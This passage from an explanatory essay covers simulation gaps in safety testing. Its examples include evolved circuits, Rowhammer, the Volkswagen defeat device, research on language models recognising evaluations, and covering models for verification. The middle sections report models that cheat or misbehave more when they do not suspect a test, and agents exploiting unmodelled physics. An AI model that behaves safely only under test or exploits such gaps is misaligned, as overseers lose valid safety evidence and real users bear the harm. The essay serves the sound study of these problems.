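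The scoring rule contributed to this result. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward stronger output, even if it was only noise, to get the search started. A circuit could therefore raise its score by amplifying any signal.

Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. One group of circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply. After being reloaded, they worked with the iron on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order.

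Adding the missing physics to a simulator helped in one of these cases but not in another. The simulated circuit worked when the researchers represented the oscilloscope as a single resistor. For the oscillators, they simulated all the parasitic capacitance they expected (unintended storage of charge between neighbouring conductors), but the circuits still failed to oscillate in simulation. Bird and Layzell suspect that the programmable switches contributed in a way that nobody could measure from outside.

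Layzell warned that standard circuit simulators assume, and are tuned for, conventional uses of their components. Most simulations of one common transistor used a current gain of 350, while the gain of real ones ranged from 200 to 800. Conventional designs tolerate this variation because engineers choose layouts that work at any gain above a minimum, but an evolved circuit may depend on the exact value.

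### Rowhammer

Thompson and Layzell used unusual laboratory hardware, but ordinary computers have a similar weakness called Rowhammer. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory system restores every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and each row has a control wire, the wordline, whose voltage rises when the computer opens the row and falls when the computer closes it.

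Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly switching the voltage on the wire that controls a row of memory cells makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If a cell loses too much before the next refresh, its bit flips. A program that only accesses its own data can therefore corrupt data it has no permission to change. They found these errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses could cause an error, and in the worst modules up to one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

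Ordinary use rarely comes near that threshold. In the 2014 tests, the hardware could open rows about 1.14 million times between refreshes, or about 35 times per row if spread evenly over the 32,768 rows of one memory bank. A simulator that omitted the effect would have correctly predicted memory contents for any program that spread its accesses this way.

Even a detailed physical model can be wrong about what an exploit does. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes how defects in the silicon, called charge traps, capture electrons while a wordline's voltage is high and release them when it falls. Some of the electrons then drift into a neighbouring cell. Existing device models predicted that in one important situation bits would flip almost entirely from 1 to 0, but real chips showed flips in both directions. The models matched the chips only after the researchers accounted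 for the two wordlines' different distances from the cell and the uneven distribution of the traps.

A simulator that included Rowhammer would still have omitted another effect that flips bits. *RowPress* (2023) reports tests of 164 chips in which leaving a row open for a long time flipped nearby bits. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells affected were also vulnerable to Rowhammer, so a simulator that modeled only Rowhammer would have missed almost all of them.

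The problem has worsened as memory cells have shrunk. *HARE* (Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of accesses needed to cause an error fell more than tenfold in less than a decade. *Phoenix*, a paper on the newer DDR5 memory, reports bit flips on all 15 devices tested, despite their more sophisticated protection. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that these systems lacked a protection that tracks every row and relied on measures that only reduce the risk.

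One of those measures, error correction, commonly repairs one flipped bit in each 64-bit word, which is enough when faults are rare and scattered. In one 2-gigabyte module, Kim and colleagues found about 184,000 words with two or more vulnerable bits. Graphics processors have the same weakness. *GPUHammer* describes the first bit flips on a separate graphics card, eight in all, and Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction. In August 2026, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that researchers had defeated this protection on four workstation cards.

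### Five conditions for an exploitable omission

Every simulator omits countless variables, and an agent can use very few of them. To see which, let $x$ be a quantity that matters, $u$ the agent's action and $z$ an omitted variable. In the world, the next value of $x$ is

$$x' = f(x, u, z)$$

The simulator uses the same rule but holds $z$ at a fixed value $\bar z$. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the real and simulated values of $x$ after $t$ steps of the same actions. While this difference is small, it changes by roughly

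$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b\,(z_t - \bar z)$$

Here $a$ is the share of an existing difference that survives one step, and $b$ is the strength with which $z$ acts on $x$. If each unit of $x$ is worth $c$ to the agent, the omitted physics is worth the following to it after $n$ steps:

$$c\,e_n = c\,b\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} a^{\,n-1-t}\,(z_t - \bar z)$$

An agent can exploit the omission if it can make this sum large and positive. For that to happen, the physics must meet four conditions and the agent must meet a fifth.

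1. The agent's actions influence $z$, or change how strongly $z$ acts on $x$. The evolved radio could not alter the signals from the computers, but its wiring determined how much of them reached its output.
2. The effect repeats reliably. If $b$ changes sign unpredictably, the agent cannot tell which action will help.
3. Feedback or a threshold amplifies the effect. When $a$ is above 1, a difference grows by itself. A threshold does not appear in the linear formula, but it can turn a slight loss of charge into a flipped bit.
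4. The effect bears on something the agent gains from, so $c$ is not zero.
5. The agent can discover the effect, by trial or from what it already knows.

| Condition | Thompson's circuit | Evolved radio | Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Active cells disturb their neighbours. | The wiring creates an aerial. | Opening a row changes the charge nearby. |
| Reliability | Steady on one patch of silicon, within 10 °C | Steady while nearby computers transmit | The same bits flip, but the threshold drifts. |
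| Amplification | Feedback loops of high-gain transistors | Transistors that amplify the signal | A bit flips once its charge has changed enough. |
| Gain | A higher score | A higher score | Power to change protected data |
| Discovery | About 200,000 trials on the chip | Trials on real hardware | Tests by people who understood memory chips |

The positions of individual air molecules don't meet these conditions, because collisions erase a drone's influence on them almost at once and $a$ is close to 0. The temperature of a robot's motors comes closer to meeting them. The robot's own movements raise it predictably, the heat lasts for minutes, and there is a threshold if a motor cuts out at a certain temperature. Whether the robot gains anything depends on its task.

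The third condition is less strict than the others. If $a$ is exactly 1, differences neither grow nor fade, but an agent can still build up a large effect by repeating a small one often enough.

### Random and chosen signs

Imagine a gate with a latch that a simulator treats as fixed. In reality, each time a robot bumps the gate, the latch shifts by 0.1% of the distance needed to release it, one way or the other depending on which side the robot hits. If the side is random, the shifts mostly cancel. Over 10,000 bumps, the latch typically ends up this far from where it started:

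$$0.1\% \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10\%$$

This is the standard deviation of the sum. Reaching 100% would take a deviation ten times as large, which is so unlikely that the builder can reasonably call the latch fixed. If the robot chooses the side, every shift adds to the last:

$$0.1\% \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000\%$$

The latch opens after the first 1,000 bumps. The physics and the simulator's error at each step are the same in both cases. Averaging fails because the agent's actions stop the small motions from cancelling. An agent that chooses the sign also moves the result towards the worst case that the simulation lemma allows.

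Over $n$ steps, choosing the sign of each shift produces a total $\sqrt{n}$ times the one from random signs, so the advantage grows with the length of the task. A test of 100 steps would understate it, because the chosen total would be only ten times the random one, and both would be too small to notice. If each shift multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, choosing the sign has a much larger effect. Ten thousand increases of 0.1% multiply a quantity by about 22,000, while random increases and decreases of the same size usually leave it within about 10% of its starting value.

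A robot can open the latch even if it chooses the correct side only slightly more often than chance. If it hits that side 51% of the time, 10,000 bumps move the latch 20% of the way on average, and about 50,000 would open it. This can also happen without any deliberate choice. A delivery robot that always turns left at the gate may hit the latch on the same side every day because its route never changes.

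A restoring force changes the result. Suppose a spring removes 1% of the latch's displacement after each bump, so that $a = 0.99$. Then even a robot that always picks the right side can move the latch only to about

$$\frac{0.1\%}{1 - 0.99} = 10\%$$

and the gate stays shut for ever. With random bumps the typical displacement is about 0.7%. A builder who asks whether an omitted effect can be ignored therefore needs to know how quickly it fades, as well as how large it is in one step.

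Refreshing memory acts like this spring, because it restores the charge before the losses add up. Kim and colleagues found that eliminating the errors in the worst modules meant refreshing them almost eight times as often as the standard required. They proposed a method with less overhead, in which each use of a row has a small chance of triggering a refresh of its neighbours, so rows that are disturbed more often are also refreshed more often.

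That protection depends on the threshold too. If each access had a 1-in-1,000 chance of refreshing the neighbouring row, the probability of 139,000 consecutive accesses without a refresh would be less than $10^{-60}$. If the threshold fell to 4,000 accesses, the probability would be about 2%, and a program that kept trying would soon succeed. A safety argument that relies on ignoring an effect can likewise become invalid when the hardware changes.

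### How fragile the exploits are

Thompson's results partly support the objection that behaviour built on such subtle physics will be too delicate to matter outside the laboratory. His circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced while it evolved. Beyond that range, when he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cold evening, the output for one of the tones briefly pulsed to the wrong voltage. Layzell notes that most commercial chips work over about ±60 °C.

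When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the previously best circuit's score also fell by about 7%. Layzell describes this as a failure to work, which is fair for a device that must give a steady output, but the circuit kept most of its ability.

But another member of the same population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. Those generations took about 5,000 trials, or roughly seven hours, compared with 200,000 trials for the original. A fixed policy that relies on a peculiarity of one machine may therefore lose its advantage on the next, but an agent that keeps learning can recover it in a small fraction of the original number of trials.

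Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He was not certain this would work. If it did, circuits could no longer rely on the quirks of a single chip, but they could still use any physics that all the chips share. Varying the conditions can therefore make an exploit more robust instead of eliminating it.

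Rowhammer bit flips occur at "consistently predictable bit locations", according to Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer*. But *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports from tests of 164 chips that the number of accesses needed to cause a flip changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next.

This unpredictability hurts the defender more than the attacker. An attacker may need only one success among many attempts, while a protection set just below the measured threshold fails as soon as the threshold drops. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) concludes that relying on a single measurement requires a safety margin of at least 21%. Bostancı and colleagues modelled systems whose protection relied on one round of measurements, and 99.9% of a million trials ended in an error that the chip could not correct. Making such errors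 negligible required a larger margin, with the threshold at which the protection acts cut in half.

### Whether the agent can find out

A policy trained only in simulation cannot learn an effect that the simulator lacks. If $z$ never changes in the simulator, no action is rewarded for changing it, so training cannot favor actions for their effect on $z$. Bird and Layzell extend the argument to sensing. A simulation's author must specify how each part of the environment affects each sensor, so in practice a simulated device cannot evolve a new kind of sensor as the radio did. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, similarly observes that simulated organisms cannot evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those their designer provided.

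This offers protection if the policy stays fixed after training and has learned only from the simulation. Accidents are still possible, as with the robot that always turns left, but training has not optimized the policy to find them.

The protection ends when the agent learns in the world. Suppose the robot at the gate can measure how far the latch moves, with a random error of 1% of the full distance on each reading. It learns almost nothing from one bump, because the latch shifts by only 0.1%. Averaging 400 readings reduces the error to 0.05%, small enough to identify which side works with about 98% confidence. At one bump per second, the robot could find the right side and then open the gate in less than half an hour.

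Learning by trial and error requires some sign of progress. Thompson's first attempts failed because he scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. The circuit evolved after he began to measure the average voltage, so that slight improvements earned slightly higher scores. With Rowhammer, a program that can only read its memory sees no sign of progress, because the data stay the same until enough charge has leaked to flip a bit. A threshold can therefore make an omitted effect useful but also hard for an agent to find by random exploration.

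An agent that already knows some physics does not need a trail of evidence to find an omitted effect. People understood long before 2014 that tightly packed memory cells might disturb one another, and they knew what to test. A language model trained on scientific papers may have learned about Rowhammer from them, even if every computer it used in training was a simulation with perfect memory. Leaving the effect out of the simulator would not remove that knowledge.

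Such an agent might try the exploit during a test and fail because the simulated memory cannot flip a bit. A tester who looks only at outcomes would count the test as a pass because the protected data stayed intact. But the agent's action log would show that it tried an exploit that could work on a real machine.

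## Agents that can recognise a simulation

An agent that tries to flip bits in a simulated memory chip at least leaves a trace in its action log. If it could tell that the computer was simulated, it might not try, and the log would contain nothing suspicious. One observable difference between the simulation and the real world is enough to reveal the simulation, even if that difference is irrelevant to the task.

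### A cue that affects only the policy

Suppose a delivery robot's simulated camera always has a clean lens, while a real lens nearly always has a few specks of dust, too small to hide a pedestrian. Under value equivalence, the builder can leave the dust out, because any policy that ignores the dust gets the same reward with or without it.

Suppose a robot's policy is to give way to pedestrians only when its camera image is spotless. When the image contains specks, the robot hits someone in 5% of runs. If 1% of real runs begin with a clean lens, it hits someone in 4.95% of real runs. In simulation, where the image is always spotless, it hits nobody, however many times the tester runs it.

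More generally, let $q_{\text{sim}}$ and $q_{\text{real}}$ be the probabilities that an agent takes its situation for a test, in simulation and in the world. Let $u_{\text{test}}$ be its probability of acting unsafely when it does so, and $u_{\text{use}}$ the probability when it doesn't. If the situations are otherwise alike, the real rate of unsafe acts exceeds the simulated rate by

$$(q_{\text{sim}} - q_{\text{real}})\,(u_{\text{use}} - u_{\text{test}})$$

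The first factor measures recognition, and the second measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on it. If an agent recognises every test but behaves the same, the second factor is zero and its test results are still valid. If the product is negative, the test makes the agent look more dangerous than it is.

A builder who cannot be sure that the second factor is small has to make the first one small, which calls for a stricter standard than equal value. The agent must be unable to distinguish the simulation from the world. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two in the probability of anything the agent could observe before it acts. Then, whatever rule connects its observations to its next action,

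$$|P_{\text{sim}}(\text{unsafe}) - P_{\text{real}}(\text{unsafe})| \le \delta$$

This standard applies to one agent's senses and memory, so differences that the agent cannot sense don't count. But an agent with a long memory can compare many readings and detect differences too small to notice in any one of them. If the random error in a real distance sensor is 5% larger than in the simulated one, a single reading gives the agent almost no help in telling the two apart. With 3,200 independent readings, it could do so with about 98% accuracy, and a sensor that takes 100 readings a second supplies that many in 32 seconds.

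A policy trained only on images without specks would learn to act unsafely when specks appear only by accident. If an agent is reliably safe in tests and unsafe elsewhere, that pattern must have another cause, such as selection that acts on the agent both inside and outside the test.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Lehman and colleagues recount how this happened to Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs that evolve under high mutation rates. Programs that completed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to hold the replication rate constant so that he could study, on its own, resistance to harmful mutations. At every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

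Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. The test environment had always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Deleting the mutants that replicated quickly on those inputs had spared any that replicated slowly on them but quickly everywhere else. The organisms recognised the test only in the sense that they behaved differently when given its inputs, which required no understanding of tests.

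Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the organisms' normal inputs, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. If organisms cannot distinguish the test from normal use, each behaviour is equally probable in both, but a single trial cannot measure that probability. The same organism would have only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent trials. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the live population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

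### Clean cars in the laboratory

People wrote two branches into the software of Volkswagen's diesel cars, one for emissions tests and one for ordinary driving. A laboratory emissions test is a physical simulation of driving in which the car stands on rollers while its wheels follow a published speed profile. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues divide a "defeat device" into a part that monitors for a test and a part that changes the car's behaviour. The Volkswagen firmware they examined assumed a test if the engine started within certain ranges of temperature and air pressure. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed, using up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched known tests. Once the car had left the bounds of every pair, the software switched to its road settings, which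 could change the fuel injection and the recirculation of exhaust gas. The notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015 also listed steering wheel position among the signals used to detect a test. Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images.

The monitoring could be crude, because misclassifying a road trip as a test only made the car run cleaner for a while. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors' Cadillacs used a single cue, which was whether the air conditioning was on. Laboratories tested cars with it off, so when a driver turned it on, the software switched to a fuel mixture that fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

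Road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cars before anyone published an analysis of the firmware. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The two worst were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

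| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | Not among the two cars sent to the laboratory | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

These figures show a large difference in behaviour but not its cause. The third car's result on hills suggests that harder driving can also produce emissions far above the standard. The evidence that the software was checking for a test came from the firmware. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

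### What language models recognise

A simulation for testing a language model is usually a written scenario, sometimes with imitation files and tools. The model can recognise that the scenario is artificial without being programmed to, because its training text includes descriptions of tests.

The usual measure of recognition is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models transcripts from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, and found values from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three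 commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cut-off would flag tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real use. If a model acted on such a cut-off, the first factor in the formula would be at least 0.53. For a model with an AUROC of 0.76, it would be at least 0.31. Two features of the study may inflate these figures. The researchers asked the models outright whether each transcript was a test, which models may not consider unprompted. Agent tasks, mostly coding, made up 44% of the real transcripts but 24% of the tests, so the type of task partly indicated which transcripts were tests.

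Other researchers study the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a similar internal distinction. Models also sometimes mention the test in their written reasoning. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. All these results concern only recognition, and a model may hold information about its situation without ever using it.

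### Whether the models act on it

To measure the second factor, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation without changing the task. Anthropic has done this by suppressing internal signals associated with tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing some of these signals in Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card of a later Claude model, which reports that suppressing one such signal moderately increased misbehaviour. Suppressing random signals had much less effect, so the increase was probably not just the result of general damage to the model.

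An easier method is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and told them that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

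OpenAI's results are different. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent has to respond properly to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The sentence that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect. Recognising a test may therefore matter less than guessing its purpose, and a wrong guess can make a safe agent look unsafe.

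The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model, combines the two factors in one figure. Its reviewers judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether to trust the safety results more or less.

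### More realistic tests

Removing the cues is worthwhile for crude ones, such as a constant input or a car whose steering wheel never moves. But the tester has to find every cue the agent can use, and newer models have been better at finding them. It is also hard to confirm that the agent no longer recognises the simulation. Li and colleagues note that models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so fewer mentions may mean only that the model writes less down. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any indirect measure of realism requires data from deployment, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

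Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much*, proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods from models' training text. Cam's argument is mainly conceptual, and experiments are still under way. Filtering would also miss cues that come from the test itself, such as a simulated tool that returns impossible results.

### Tests built from real records

A tester can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in conventional tests.

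Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted frequencies were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous release. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including tools whose state they could not reproduce. They estimate that with a perfectly reproduced environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

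Old records also contain signs of which model produced them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in each conversation with new ones, and the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. The records also cover only what people asked of an earlier model. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where an agent may be able to do more harm. Even if the records covered every kind of use, a sample of 100,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of missing an act that occurs once in a million conversations.

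Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on one such collection were weaker but still informative.

### Checks on the road

Measuring the agent in real use avoids the problem of imitating real use. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA stopped relying on laboratory tests alone (NACS, *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, 2015). California's air regulator, CARB, also began new tests for defeat devices. Within about six weeks, it told Volkswagen that it had found evidence of one in cars with larger, 3-litre engines (CARB, 2015).

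Testers give up control over the conditions when they check cars on the road. The Volkswagen with urea injection stayed below the limit on some flat stretches of highway at a steady speed, so a short check there would have passed it. Covering more conditions takes time. ICCT (2014), a report from the research group that commissioned the West Virginia study, covers 15 cars and more than 140 hours of driving. A car that carries measuring equipment also differs from an ordinary one, and software could in principle use that difference as another cue that the car is being tested.

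The greater difficulty is that a field check finds harm only after it has begun. The EPA's notice covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which had been polluting all that time. Regulators can recall a car that emits too much, but a recall comes too late if an agent's first unsafe act kills someone.

### Making real use resemble the test

The builder can also raise $q_{\text{real}}$ to match $q_{\text{sim}}$. If software removed the specks from every image the delivery robot received, the robot would give way to pedestrians on the street as it does in simulation. Ivanov argues that the aim is for models to be unable to tell tests from real use, and that it is acceptable if they suspect a test during real use as a result. In an online discussion of the OpenAI forecasts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one participant reports that models already tend to suspect a test when a tool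 fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation.

This leaves the unsafe branch of the robot's policy in place. If the image-cleaning software fails, or the policy also responds to another cue, the robot stops giving way. Real use also has features that nobody can disguise for long, such as people who respond to what the agent did last week.

The method also assumes that agents behave better when they suspect a test. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave badly because it has concluded that its actions have no consequences. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use, so making real use look more like those tests could make them less safe.

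## Models that cover what they omit

A simulator can leave physics out and still support a firm conclusion about safety, provided that it allows for everything the missing physics might do. Computer scientists call this kind of model an over-approximation. Every behaviour that the world can produce is also a behaviour of the model, and the model may include others that never happen. If $B$ stands for a set of possible behaviours and $U$ for those that reach an unsafe state, then

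$$B_{\text{world}} \subseteq B_{\text{model}} \;\text{ and }\; B_{\text{model}} \cap U = \varnothing \quad\Rightarrow\quad B_{\text{world}} \cap U = \varnothing$$

If no behaviour of the model reaches an unsafe state, no behaviour of the real system does either. Such a model can raise false alarms but cannot pass an unsafe system. Most of the simulators described so far are best-guess models, which are built to predict what will probably happen, and their omissions can cause either error.

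### Braking from 20 metres per second

Suppose a car travels at $v = 20$ m/s and brakes with a constant deceleration $a$ after a reaction delay $t_r$. Its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A best-guess model uses one typical deceleration, while a covering model uses a range that covers worn brake pads and wet roads as well as ideal conditions.

| Model | Deceleration | Delay | Stopping distance |
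|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 6 m/s² | None | 33 m |
| Covering range | 4 to 8 m/s² | None | 25 to 50 m |
| Covering range with delay | 4 to 8 m/s² | 0 to 0.3 s | 25 to 56 m |

Domain randomisation also uses ranges, but it tries only the values it draws. If the deceleration and delay vary evenly and independently over these ranges, only about one draw in 600 gives a distance above 55 m, so a hundred simulated stops would have about an 85% chance of including no such distance. A covering model has to account for every combination. Programs do this by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the model could be in at each time step. For the car, checking the weakest braking with the longest delay is enough.

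A worst case of 56 m is too cautious for a team whose car detects obstacles 45 m ahead, since the car would fail the test at this speed. The team has to decide which detail to add. Changing the best guess for deceleration from 6 to 6.2 m/s² wouldn't affect the worst case, and neither would measuring the strongest braking more accurately. Eliminating the delay would only reduce the worst case to 50 m. But if the team could show that the deceleration never falls below 5.2 m/s², the worst case would be under 45 m even with the full delay. The team therefore needs to find out when the braking gets as weak as 4 m/s².

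### Adding only the distinction that matters

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated this kind of choice for computer hardware and software. The method first merges the detailed model's states into groups. The coarse model can step from one group to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second. Merging is safe even when the states carry different risks, because any danger that can be reached from one member can be reached from the group. For example, a doorway with no collisions and one with two per thousand passes would become a single doorway where a collision is possible.

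The method then repeats three steps:

1. Search the coarse model for a run that violates the safety claim. If there is none, the claim also holds in the detailed model.
2. Replay the run in the detailed model. If it can happen there, report a real failure.
3. If the replay gets stuck, split the group where it stopped, so that the states it could reach are separate from those that let the coarse run continue. Return to the first step.

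Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with 12 states in four groups of three. The coarse model contains a run through all four groups. In the detailed model, the run can reach only state 9 in the third group, and state 9 has no step to the fourth. State 7 has such a step, but the run can't reach it. Separating 7 from 9 removes the false failure, and the other groups can stay as they were.

The braking model may produce a similar false failure. Suppose that deceleration falls below 6 m/s² only on wet roads, where the car's software limits its speed to 17 m/s. A model that doesn't record whether the road is wet combines the speed allowed on a dry road with the grip of a wet one, which gives the 56 m. Replaying the failure in a model that includes the road surface shows that this combination cannot occur. Once the team's model distinguishes wet roads from dry ones, the worst cases are 39 m on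 a dry road and 41 m on a wet one, and the car passes. The team can leave out tyre rubber and water depth, but it needs to cover errors by the wet-road sensor, because a car that mistakes a wet road for a dry one can again need 56 m.

Clarke and colleagues tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Engineers had already reduced its description by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, but two leading verification programs still could not handle it. The new method simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. Finding the coarsest split that removes a false failure is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, so the program used a quicker rule that may split more than necessary.

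The method has two limits when applied to robots. First, it works for claims about every possible run, such as "the car never hits anyone", but it can't show that a good run exists, such as a route to the hospital, because the coarse model may contain routes that the world lacks. Second, Clarke and colleagues could check failures against a complete detailed model, the chip's design. A team testing a car has to replay failures in a detailed simulator or on a track, and neither includes everything, so a failure that doesn't recur there may still be real.

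### Widening a model until it contains the measurements

The braking result also depends on the range of 4 to 8 m/s² being wide enough. In conformance testing, engineers derive such ranges from measurements. They add uncertain terms to a best-guess model and widen the ranges of those terms just enough for the model to contain every measured run.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) did this for a car brake on a test bench. In each of eight tests, the brake was applied at a speed equivalent to 100 km/h while sensors recorded its pressure and torque for 1.5 seconds. The tests differed in temperature, moisture and corrosion. One best-guess model fitted to six of the tests had a mean squared error in pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to a single test. With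 six uncertain terms added, the model contained all six runs and also the two that had been held back. The held-back tests were not a severe check, because each of their conditions already appeared separately in the other six.

If the tests and future runs come from the same conditions, the expected probability that the model contains a new run is at least

$$1 - \frac{p}{n+1}$$

where $p$ is the number of fitted ranges and $n$ the number of tests. With six of each, this guarantees only 14%. Raising it to 95% would take 119 tests, and limiting uncovered runs to one in a million would take about six million. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more tests and more varied commands, since all eight tests used the same sequence of pressure commands.

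When the researchers changed the brake's software to double the gain of the pressure controller, the pressure rose between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds faster than the model allowed. They widened the ranges to include this new run without repeating the whole fit. Before such a measurement exists, engineers can widen the ranges by judgement, but without a statistical guarantee.

It also matters whether a model contains each measurement separately or can reproduce a whole run. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares the two kinds of model. Suppose a pendulum always stays on one side of centre, either left or right. A model that allows both sides at every moment contains each measurement, but it also allows the pendulum to jump between them. In experiments on a simulated pendulum, a simulated drone and data from an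 industrial robot, models fitted to separate measurements reproduced none of the unseen runs in full. The stricter models reproduced nearly all of them, and the range of outputs they allowed was hardly any wider.

A model that covers each moment separately is enough to show that a robot never enters a forbidden area. A claim that depends on the order of events, such as an alarm always sounding before the motor cuts out, requires a model that covers whole runs.

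Engineers can also fit covering models to separate parts and join them. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues proved that the joined model covers the joined system if the parts affect one another only through the connections in the diagram. In Thompson's evolved circuit, cells affected their neighbours without any such connection, so joining even perfect models of the separate cells would not have covered the circuit. When Lützow, Urbano and colleagues joined a model of the brake's hydraulics to one of its friction, the result was more cautious than a model fitted to both together.

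### Searching in a cheap simulator first

Refinement means finding a failure in a coarse model and then checking it in a detailed one. Testers can follow the same order to save computation even when the coarse simulator does not cover the detailed one.

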